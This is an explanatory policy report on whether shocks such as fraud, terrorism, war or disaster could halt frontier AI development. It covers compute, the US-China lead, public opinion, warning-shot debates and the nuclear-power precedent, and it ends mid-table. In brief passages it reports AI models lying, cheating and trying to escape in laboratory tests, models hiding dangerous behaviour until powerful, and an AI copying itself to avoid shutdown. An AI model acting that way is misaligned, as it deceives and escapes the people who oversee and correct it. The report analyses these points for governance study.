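# Could fraud, terrorism or another shock halt frontier AI development?

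## What a halt would mean, and what frontier AI depends on

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of this work. They train each new model on very large numbers of specialised chips, and a single company can now spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing. Some people want the work to stop or slow down because they fear that AI will escape human control or help someone build a weapon. Investors and governments have their own reasons to wonder how sturdy the industry is. Both groups want to know whether a sudden event, such as a huge fraud, a terrorist attack, a war or an accident, could end frontier AI development or delay it long enough to matter.

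### Halt, pause and slowdown

In this report, a *halt* means that all leading developers stop training more capable models for at least a year. A *pause* is a stop that lasts days to months or applies to only some developers. A *slowdown* means that progress continues, but more slowly than it otherwise would have.

A pause, a slowdown and a halt differ enormously in how hard they are to bring about. One company's managers can order a pause in an afternoon. Nobody has to order a slowdown, because more expensive credit or a late delivery of chips is enough to cause one, and people may notice it only by comparing progress with the earlier trend. A halt requires every leading developer to stop, including companies that answer to rival governments, and to stay stopped while each has reason to suspect that the others are continuing.

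An even stricter version comes from *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks AI's present course is quite likely to end in human extinction. Its "Halt" is a global moratorium on both developing and deploying frontier systems. It would last until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophe, which could take decades. The agenda distinguishes the Halt from an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery governments would need to impose one. A shock might well make governments willing to impose a halt without giving them any of that machinery. The agenda also describes a world in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, which is a slowdown rather than a halt because nobody has agreed to stop.

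In September, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposed a much milder "pacing" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take longer to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The delays sought by people who want slower development therefore range from about a year to several decades, and a three-month delay caused by a shock would be too short for any of them.

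Stopping training also leaves existing models running. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop past human level, lists large groups of cooperating AI agents as one route to greater capability. Developers could presumably make some progress this way with the models they already have, even during a genuine halt in training.

### Money, permission and hardware

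Developers need money, permission and hardware, and a sudden event could take away any of these. They also need skilled staff and data, but it is hard to think of one event that would remove those from every company at once.

Most of the money goes on *compute*, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, and the calculations they perform. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI progress. Epoch AI estimated that industry-wide capital expenditure on AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year in May.

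Permission means law and public tolerance. The US federal government currently grants it freely. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so it gives the government no power to stop a training run. After a shock, officials would have to find that power in another law or pass a new one.

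Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They need a steady supply of new chips to keep growing. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, so they would lose it if they could no longer pay. A loss of outside funding would hurt Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory less, because their parent companies own huge numbers of chips.

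These numbers understate the slack in AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, and OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users. A company with that split could lose a third of its chips and keep its research at full strength by serving far fewer customers, though the lost revenue could strain its finances.

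### Who the leading developers are

A halt has to bind all the leading developers, so it matters how many there are. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) classes organisations as frontier developers if they have the most compute, or if they have less but still compete globally on capability, as the leading Chinese laboratories do. The five with the most compute are all American. Measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025 were 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These estimates are very uncertain, and Google DeepMind's figure could be anything from 1.0 to 2.5 million. But no company dominates, since on the central estimates OpenAI had about 28% of the five companies'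 total.

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, gives a different count of frontier developers, with three leading American companies and a changing group of dozens in China. On either count, a halt would have to hold in two rival countries.

The United States has a fairly short lead over China in frontier AI. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models could widen the gap to as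 much as nine months.

Stanford's 2026 AI Index seems to conflict with this. As summarized by Caixin Global (2026), it counts 50 American models to China's 30 but puts the performance gap between the best of each at only 2.7%. The two findings are compatible, because small differences in score at the top can represent many months of work. OpenAI took eight months to get from GPT-5, which scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, to GPT-5.5, which scored 158. That index combines many tests into one scale.

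Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, complicate any attempt to halt frontier AI. Epoch AI reported in May that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. The lag is somewhat longer for skill at cyberattack and defence. It was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported an earlier estimate of four to seven months by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI regards the risk of misuse from releasing a dangerous open-weight model as irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies. A halt would therefore stop the leading developers but leave everyone else free to use, modify and study systems only a few months behind.

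### Four kinds of shock

A shock is a sudden event that changes the money, permission or hardware available to AI developers. The candidates fall into four kinds.

| Kind of shock | Need it mainly strikes | Route to an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud or a crash in the AI industry | Money | Investors and lenders pull out |
| Harm done with AI, such as fraud, cyberattacks or terrorism | Permission | Voters and governments turn against further development |
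| Violence against AI companies | Permission | The public, staff and officials decide whether the work is worth the trouble, or rally to the victims |
| War or disaster | Hardware | Data centres, power or deliveries of new chips disappear |

The sorting is rough, since a war frightens investors as well as destroying equipment, and a crash soon leads companies to order fewer chips. Violence could also damage hardware, though a small attack would barely reduce a stock of chips spread over many owners and sites.

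Losing chips or funds slows AI development whatever anyone thinks about AI, but permission disappears only if people decide to withdraw it, and they may decide the opposite. Amodei, in the sequel to his essay, argues that well-built AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against carelessly built or maliciously used AI. A government that had just suffered an AI-assisted attack might agree and ask for more AI sooner.

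### How much delay a shock causes

The length of an interruption says little by itself about how far it sets the frontier back. Some work usually continues, and developers make up some of the lost ground afterwards. A simple formula takes both into account:

D = T(1 − r) − c

The delay in months is D = T(1 − r) − c, where T is how many months the shock lasts, r is the share of normal progress that continues during it, and c is the number of months regained afterwards. During the shock, the frontier advances by rT months' worth of normal progress instead of T, which leaves it T(1 − r) months behind before any time is regained.

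Suppose a shock lasts 12 months, progress continues at 40% of its normal speed, and developers later regain 3 months. The shock then sets the frontier back by D = 12 × 0.6 − 3 = 4.2 months. The calculation also works in index points. The frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At 40% of that rate, it would rise by 5.6 points during the shock, 8.4 fewer than normal. Regaining 3 months would recover 3.5 of those points, and the remaining 4.9 equal 4.2 months of normal progress.

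If development stops completely and nobody catches up afterward, r and c are both zero and the delay D equals the shock's length T. If c is larger than T(1 − r), D is negative, which means the shock sped up frontier development. That could happen if a frightened government spent heavily on AI.

The hard part is estimating r. Genewein and colleagues break the growth of AI into three yearly factors. Each year, the computing that chips provide per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on chips grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold. The product is a little over 11, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is proportional to its logarithm. Better chips account for about 17%, more spending for 38% and better algorithms for 45%.

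If spending stops growing for a year but does not fall, progress loses the 38% and r is about 0.62, for a delay of roughly four and a half months before any catching up. If developers also get no better chips, only algorithms keep improving, r drops to about 0.45 and the delay is six and a half months. These estimates are crude. They assume that capability rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, which Genewein and colleagues treat as an open question, and that algorithms improve just as fast when computing is scarce. The second assumption is too optimistic, since researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on chips. But some estimates put algorithmic progress at sixfold a year, and Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. Both would raise the share of progress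 that continues after a loss of funding.

### Why a stop at one company need not delay the frontier

The frontier is the most capable model any company has made, so it does not move back if the company in third place stops. If the leader stops, progress at the frontier pauses until the runner-up catches up. Provided the other companies keep up their pace, that delay is at most as long as the leader's lead.

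Those leads are short. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. At a rate of 14 points a year, GPT-5.5 Pro is less than four months ahead of Muse Spark, and the margins of error overlap. Companies keep stronger models unreleased, so the true gaps may be wider. But if a shock hit one company, its rivals would also gain some of the customers, staff and rented chips it lost. SpaceX already rents some of its data centre capacity to both Anthropic and Google. The argument would not hold if the shock spread, either because the same investors lost confidence in the whole industry or because the same law bound every company.

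Suppose all American developers stopped for a year while Chinese developers carried on. If the Chinese laboratories started seven months behind and kept their usual pace, they would reach the old frontier after seven months and spend the other five extending it. The frontier would be delayed by seven months instead of 12, which corresponds to an r of about 0.4, and China would have taken the lead.

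The weak point is the assumption that Chinese developers would keep their usual pace. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argue that the important question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. China's capability comes partly from domestic chips, talent and data, and partly from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage and above all distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation would still help Chinese developers catch up with American models that had stopped improving, but it would help much less with surpassing them, because there would be no stronger model left to learn from.

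## How a shocking event leads to restrictions, or fails to

For a shock to cost developers their permission to continue, it has to change minds and then laws, and it can fail at any stage. People have to notice the event, conclude that AI caused it, and blame AI developers rather than, say, the criminal who used their product. Someone must have a remedy ready, enough politicians must vote for it, and officials must be able to enforce it.

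Suppose each of these six steps has a 70% chance of succeeding once the one before it has. The chance of an enforced restriction is then 0.7⁶, or about 12%. The 70% is invented, but the multiplication helps explain why so many disasters lead to little new law. A single weak step can also make a restriction unlikely. If five steps each have a 90% chance and blame has only 10%, the total is about 6%. A terrible event would raise several of the chances at once, particularly for notice and votes, but it would raise the chance of enforcement much less.

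### From event to rule

People notice disruption to ordinary life more than technical severity. In 2021, criminals seeking a ransom broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. They did no physical damage, but the company shut its pipeline, drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and hardly anyone outside the security world remembers it. Part of the reason is surely that American news reaches more people.

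The cause of an AI disaster is harder to identify than the cause of a reactor explosion. If an AI system controlling equipment in intensive-care wards caused several thousand deaths, reporters would hear about them one hospital at a time. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the common cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. Even when the public knows that AI contributed to a disaster, it may not blame the developers. If a chatbot helps a terrorist, for example, most of the anger may go to the terrorist.

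*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, gives the standard account of what happens next. It describes three streams that mostly run separately. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem they should deal with, often because of a disaster or an alarming statistic. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, sometimes years before there is any demand for them. The politics stream consists of shifts in public mood, changes of government and pressure from interest groups. When the three meet, they open a *policy window*, a short period when major change is politically possible. Much then depends on what Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, people who attach a proposal they already have to whatever problem has just come up.

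The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 opened a window for new AI policy without a disaster. It had 100 million users within two months. Researchers signed open letters about the dangers, European legislators amended the EU's AI Act, and several countries founded AI safety institutes. But Britain's 2023 international summit at Bletchley Park produced only a non-binding declaration. Governments took the easy measures, and nobody had a draft treaty that the United States and China were ready to sign.

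Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied what he calls *focusing events*, which are sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a hint of greater harm. Such an event affects a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time, so officials and industry have little chance to agree on a story first. In the 1990s he compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the aftermath depended heavily on who had organised beforehand. Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for more than a decade when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act within 17 months. No comparable lobby had organised around hurricanes, and they did much less to change what Congress discussed.

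Organised groups already exist on both sides of the debate over halting AI development, including nonprofits that want a moratorium and companies that would lose a great deal from one. After a disaster, these groups would probably fight over what it meant.

The number of deaths is a poor guide to how strongly people react to a hazard. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described two qualities that help explain why. One is *dread*, which is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly, or when the people at risk are not the ones who benefit. The other is how unknown the hazard is, meaning how new it is, how hard it is to observe and how long its effects take to appear. People want stricter regulation of the hazards they dread more. College students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and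 technologies, while experts, whose rankings closely followed annual deaths, put it 20th.

Slovic also treated accidents as signals of future danger. A train crash that kills many people causes relatively little alarm beyond the victims and their families, because people know roughly how trains fail. A small accident in a poorly understood system can cause an uproar if people take it as a sign of worse to come, as they did with the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, which killed nobody. Frontier AI is new, hard to inspect and possibly catastrophic, so on Slovic's account a modest accident could provoke a very large public reaction. But people use chatbots every day, and familiarity makes a hazard less frightening. People might come to react to deaths from bad chatbot advice as they do to train crashes, though an AI system that escaped its developer's control would probably alarm them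 more.

Even a government with a majority behind it needs a workable rule. *AI Survival Stories*, a paper by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, considers what a lasting ban might cover. A rule that allowed present systems and forbade more powerful ones would require officials to enforce a vague boundary. A ban on all machine learning would be clearer, but it would outlaw a vast amount of harmless software. The philosophers see promise in controls on specialised AI chips, which are scarce and extremely difficult to make, so officials could restrict what buyers do with them. Officials would still have to build such a system after a shock, and the longer that takes, the more time the public has to lose interest.

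### Eight tests for a warning shot

People who worry about advanced AI call an event a *warning shot* if it falls short of global catastrophe but makes others take a larger future danger seriously. AI governance researchers have proposed eight criteria for a warning shot that leads to effective action.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible, given what is known about AI |
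| Timely | It happens while prevention is still possible |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression |
| Sudden | The harm comes quickly enough to give society a shared moment of alarm |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to make them reconsider what they believed |
| Attribution | People think AI caused it, whether or not they are right |
| Backlash | They turn against further AI development instead of asking for more AI |
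| Response availability | A legitimate policy is ready and has well-placed advocates |

Some of these criteria conflict. The events that make the strongest impression tend to be the least likely, and by the time an AI can cause them, it may be too late for prevention. The event also has to surprise people, yet they must understand AI well enough to recognise what it means.

A frightening development can fail to lead to restrictions if it happens gradually. Armed robots have advanced in steps, each only a little more shocking than the one before. Drones dropped tear gas on people in 2018 and again in 2024, which caused regional outrage but no lasting response. In April 2026, Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines, and journalists mostly covered robotic assaults of this kind as defence industry news.

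Backlash may be the hardest criterion to meet. The US military's Maven Smart System combines surveillance data with AI models and has an estimated 80,000 users. Vision models made its targeting about ten times faster, and language models made it another five times faster. This might alarm some people, but generals on either side of a conflict are more likely to want a better version.

People who already favour a halt arrived at the eight criteria by reasoning, without testing them on a large set of past events. The criteria work better as a list of reasons a shock might fail to bring restrictions than as strict requirements. The hole in the ozone layer, for example, was invisible to the naked eye and caused no immediate deaths, yet it helped bring about the Montreal Protocol, one of the most successful treaties ever signed.

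### Where American opinion stands

Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast. In an Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research survey of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64% held that view, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% wanted it faster (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but 54% of Republicans also thought AI was moving too fast. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025, and only 12% want less.

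Other polls give somewhat lower figures. In another September survey, half of voters said AI was moving too fast (Gold 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, and concern is growing among young adults (Park 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). The questions and samples differ, so the gap between 50% and 64% need not reflect a change in opinion.

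To lead to restrictions, a shock would have to make the majority who are already uneasy about AI care more about it. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to give AI priority, but still put inflation and the economy first. Politicians can safely ignore an opinion that most voters hold if few of them vote on it. A disaster could make AI a higher priority for voters within days, but the change might last only as long as the news coverage.

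It is unclear which party would benefit. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. President Trump has resisted a slowdown, arguing that China would gain an advantage, and 67% of adults disapprove of how he is handling AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten think it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half say the same about competing with China, the president's main argument against slowing down. An attack by a foreign power could easily change those priorities.

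None of these results shows support for a halt, because people who think AI is moving too fast may instead want safety tests, a slower rollout or protection for their jobs. The polls also cover only the United States, and a halt would have to apply in China too, where public opinion has far less direct influence on policy.

### What an international agreement needs

Past crises, from nuclear accidents to pandemics, suggest that five conditions help a shock produce an international agreement: an institution with technical expertise and diplomatic standing already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments have compatible interests, and they have a solution they can adopt quickly.

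The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, met these conditions unusually well. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were breaking down the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry spent the next ten years lobbying against regulation. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and governments signed the treaty two years later.

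The institution was the UN Environment Programme, which had already set up a framework for negotiations and whose director, Mostafa Tolba, brokered the compromises. Molina and Rowland's theory had identified a cause, although scientists did not confirm that CFCs were behind the Antarctic hole until just after the signing. The harm crossed borders because the chemicals thinned the ozone layer over every country, whichever country released them. Interests lined up partly because DuPont, a leading manufacturer, could profit from selling alternatives. The evidence also convinced George Shultz, the US secretary of state, who helped persuade an administration that disliked regulation to champion the treaty. Negotiators had designed a solution with modest first cuts that members could deepen later and trade sanctions against countries that stayed out. Every country eventually ratified the treaty,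 and the world has phased out 98% of these chemicals compared with 1990.

An AI disaster today could easily cross borders, but the other four conditions would be hard to meet. No international body has both deep expertise in AI and the standing to bring the United States and China into negotiations. Investigators might argue for months over whether the model, its user or the company that deployed it was to blame. Governments also have not built the systems that a moratorium would need.

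Compatible interests look the hardest to secure. AI companies have something like DuPont's alternatives, since they could keep selling their existing models. But Chinese models trail American ones, so China would have to accept second place for as long as a freeze lasted. DuPont's rivals could also switch to new chemicals, whereas a laboratory that is behind has no alternative that would let it catch up during a freeze.

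Slow agreement is also a problem. Countries signed a treaty two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. In two years at its recent pace, frontier AI would advance about three and a half times as far as it did from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Governments moved faster after Chernobyl, agreeing on two conventions within five months. But those conventions obliged countries to report nuclear accidents and help one another, which is much easier to accept than closing reactors.

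The five conditions are based on a handful of famous cases, and it is easy to find common features among successes in hindsight. The cases are not enough to establish which conditions are necessary, but they make it doubtful that horror alone would lead to restrictions.

### The dispute over warning shots

Some people who want a halt hope that a disaster would bring one about. Cappelen and colleagues, who develop this argument in some detail, see three obstacles to a ban on building more powerful AI: people disagree about whether AI threatens humanity, companies and governments stand to gain from it, and each developer expects its rivals to continue if it stops. Accidents could settle the disagreement. They could also help with the rivalry by creating a Schelling point, game theorists' term for an option so obvious that all sides can agree on it with little bargaining. That option might be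 a ban on whatever capability had caused the harm.

They add that the accident must clearly be the work of an AI system, and that a small change to the system must not seem enough to prevent another. Larger accidents are more persuasive but less likely to happen. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a minor accident is 80% likely and has a 0.5% chance of leading to a ban, a disaster with thousands of deaths is 10% likely with a 10% chance, and a catastrophe with millions of deaths is 1% likely with a 60% chance. They would then contribute 0.4%, 1% and 0.6% to the chance of a ban. The disaster contributes most in this example, but nobody knows the real numbers, and small changes would reverse the order.

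Cappelen and colleagues then imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody stops AI development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They conclude that preventing accidents has a hidden downside, because people won't stop AI development over a disaster that was averted. They want safety advocates to put more effort into *accident leveraging*, which means making any accident more likely to lead to a ban.

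The story is persuasive mainly because it assumes that losing the city would have led to a ban, that the ban would have lasted and spread to every country, and that nobody learned anything useful from ten years of working safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues admit that the hidden downside of preventing an accident is hard to estimate and may be negligible in any given case. They also point out that air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars kill more than a million, yet neither is banned.

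In *Automation and Its Discontents* (*Philosophy of AI*), Sterri and Skjelbred object that it is probably wrong to make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They also doubt that this strategy would work. Companies could describe a small accident as a fixable glitch, and a nearly fatal one might come too late. There might also be no warning, if dangerous systems behave well until they are powerful enough that they no longer need to.

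Cappelen and colleagues answered that they had never supported causing accidents, or allowing them in any morally relevant sense. They want to prepare for accidents that happen anyway. That is a good defence of drafting laws in advance, but their original paper goes further. It suggests that people who favour accident leveraging may have reason to prefer holding companies liable after the fact to licensing models beforehand, partly because liability is less likely to prevent accidents. Choosing a weaker safeguard partly because it is weaker is hard to distinguish from allowing the harm. It would also be bad politics because, as Sterri and Skjelbred observe, it is difficult to make convincing use of an accident you did nothing to prevent.

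Sterri and Skjelbred propose using unrest over job losses to build support for a ban. If AI replaces workers quickly, they argue, nobody will be able to dismiss mass unemployment as a glitch, and unions, small businesses and even employers' organisations could join a campaign that AI safety groups could never lead alone. Polling gives this some support, since Americans are about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. But the plan depends on rapid job losses, because gradual ones give politicians time to placate workers and leave workers blaming themselves. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people who want a ban might have to support faster automation for a while. They acknowledge that this could bring authoritarian government, raise the risk of war and leave more skilled people willing to commit atrocities.

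Cappelen and colleagues doubt that unrest over job losses would halt AI development. They know of no good example of a country permanently banning automation in a field because of labour unrest, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol under a law that grew out of similar worries. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery in nineteenth-century England. Unemployed Americans have little influence over Chinese policy, and any country that kept developing AI could expect faster growth. AI also becomes harder to give up as an economy comes to depend on it.

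Timing is another difficulty. Sterri and Skjelbred expect mass automation to come before the most dangerous systems, because investors will not keep funding AI that has no profitable use. That was a reasonable guess when developers had to sell each model to pay for the next, but it is weaker now that AI helps build its own successors. A company can use its best model for research before any employer has replaced a worker with it.

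Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also want a halt, but they warn against waiting for a disaster to cause one. *Will there be warning shots?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that the AI in any disaster humanity survives will probably be much weaker than the superintelligence they fear, so people may draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands and that the world needed better AI for defence. If the terrorist had tricked a model into helping, companies could say that a smarter model would have recognised the trick.

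Yudkowsky and Soares point out that reports of AI models lying, cheating and trying to escape in laboratory tests drew little reaction. This is weak evidence of how people would respond to a real disaster, because those incidents hurt nobody and happened in artificial settings. Their comparison with the COVID-19 pandemic is more worrying, because millions of deaths and an unresolved suspicion of a laboratory leak did not lead to a global ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous.

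They also mention a case in which a shock led to drastic action against the wrong target. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Politicians might likewise use a small disaster involving a weak AI to ban superintelligence. This weakens the worry that people will learn the wrong lesson from a disaster, since well-prepared advocates can use it to win a policy that doesn't follow from it. But the advantage goes to whichever group is best prepared, and in Washington today that could easily be the people who want to build AI faster than China.

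Sceptics about AI risk may also be very hard to persuade. A forecasting study involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock brought together people who disagreed about the danger. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1%. They expected to raise it to only 0.25% if AI caused a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage. Evidence of what AI can do mattered more to them, and they expected to go to 1% if an AI was found that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Politicians and voters may well react differently, since people can be furious about 100,000 deaths without believing in human extinction.

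Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NDTV that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would get world leaders to act on AI safety. He has also said that the head of an AI company called such a disaster the best case, because governments would then regulate. This is too strong as a claim about regulation in general. Governments founded AI safety institutes after the release of a popular chatbot, without any disaster, and they agreed to phase out CFCs before most people had suffered visible harm. The claim is more plausible for a halt, which would be a far greater sacrifice for governments and companies than those measures were. But even after such a disaster, the United States and China would still be rivals, and each would need a way to check that the other had stopped.

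## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

People who think a disaster could stop AI development often point to nuclear power. Rich countries built reactors quickly in the 1960s and 1970s and planned many more. After accidents in the United States in 1979, the Soviet Union in 1986 and Japan in 2011, most democracies built very few. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns that one large AI incident could do similar damage to AI. The precedent is stronger for parts of Europe than for the United States, where companies had almost stopped ordering reactors before the first accident.

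### Three accidents

On 28 March 1979, a water pump stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Nothing on the control panel showed that the valve was open, and the operators misread the situation and turned off pumps that were cooling the fuel. About half the core melted before engineers found the valve and closed it. People within 16 kilometres received an average dose of 0.08 millisieverts, compared with about 2 millisieverts a year from natural sources, according to *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013). No study has found any harm to health. The clean-up cost about $1 billion.

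After the Three Mile Island accident, American support for nuclear power fell from about 60% to an even split. By 1984, nearly two-thirds opposed building more plants, according to CNAS. A presidential commission recommended postponing new operating licences, and regulators tightened their rules. Between 1980 and 1984, utilities cancelled 32 reactors already under construction, which they had done only three times before the accident (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024, *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*). Nobody began building another American reactor for about 30 years. Sweden held a referendum and decided to give up nuclear power by 2010.

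Chernobyl was far worse. On 26 April 1986, operators in Soviet Ukraine ran a badly planned test on a reactor whose power rose as its cooling water boiled away. Explosions wrecked the building, and a fire spread radioactive material over Europe for about ten days. The World Nuclear Association (2021), an industry body, counts 46 deaths so far, while the World Health Organization expected about 2,200 deaths among the clean-up workers. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* gives an estimate of tens of thousands of cancers across Europe over 80 years, most of them undetectable against the normal rate. Soviet authorities moved more than 300,000 people, and the emergency response and clean-up cost about $68 billion in 2019 dollars.

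Italy's government approved a plan for new reactors about five weeks before the Chernobyl explosion, according to *The "go-stop-go" of Italian civil nuclear programs* (2017). After a referendum in 1987, Italy abandoned the plan and closed its existing plants. Finland stopped building reactors and did not decide on another until the 2000s. Worldwide, about 20 reactors opened each year in the 15 years before Chernobyl, but five years after it the average had fallen to four.

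The Fukushima accident began with an earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011. A wave about 14 metres high overwhelmed the plant's defences and disabled the generators that powered its cooling, so three reactor cores melted. The tsunami killed around 20,000 people, but radiation caused no immediate deaths. About 85,000 people had to leave the area around the plant.

Within three days of the Fukushima accident, Germany's government cancelled its recent extensions of reactors' lives, and it soon promised to close every reactor by 2022. Switzerland also chose a phase-out, and Japan suspended all 54 of its reactors, though it has since restarted some. China stopped approving new reactors while it reviewed their safety, then lowered its unofficial goal for 2020 from 86 gigawatts to around 60, still about five times its capacity at the time (The New York Times, 2011, *After Fukushima, Does Nuclear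 Power Have a Future?*). In the United States, support for nuclear power fell from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016, but the drop was slow and other events may have contributed.

### American reactors were in trouble before 1979

American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Koomey (2013) says on his website that the accident was not the main driver of the decline.

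Money was the main problem. The oil crisis of 1973 brought inflation and high interest rates, which especially hurt plants that were expensive to build and earned nothing until they opened. Some projects went tenfold over budget. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than planners had expected. In 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that the country would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016, but about 500 would have covered its average consumption that year. Companies had also ordered many different designs, so they learned little from one project that they could use on the next. A group of utilities in Washington state tried to build five plants on three sites with three designs, and the project's failure led to the second-largest municipal bond default in American history.

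Poberejsky and Gex reply that utilities cancelled more reactors between 1979 and 1984 than in all the years before, and that three-quarters of all cancellations during construction came in that period. Both sides have a point, because ordering a reactor and finishing one are separate decisions. An accident in 1979 cannot explain why utilities stopped ordering in 1978, but it could easily have persuaded them to abandon half-built plants, since new safety rules made these more expensive to finish and local opposition delayed them. Some of those plants would probably have been abandoned anyway, because their owners had overestimated how much electricity they would sell. The accident may also have discouraged utilities from ordering again once inflation fell, but that is harder to prove.

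### Four estimates that disagree

CNAS gives figures for the worldwide effect of the accidents, but other researchers have reached very different results. The largest study of Chernobyl is *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a preliminary economics paper.

| Source | What it measures | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Reactor construction worldwide | 72% decline | Countries over 90% less likely to build |
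| Makarin and colleagues | Yearly growth in operating reactors, 34 countries | Little sign of an effect in the US | 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors per country per year |
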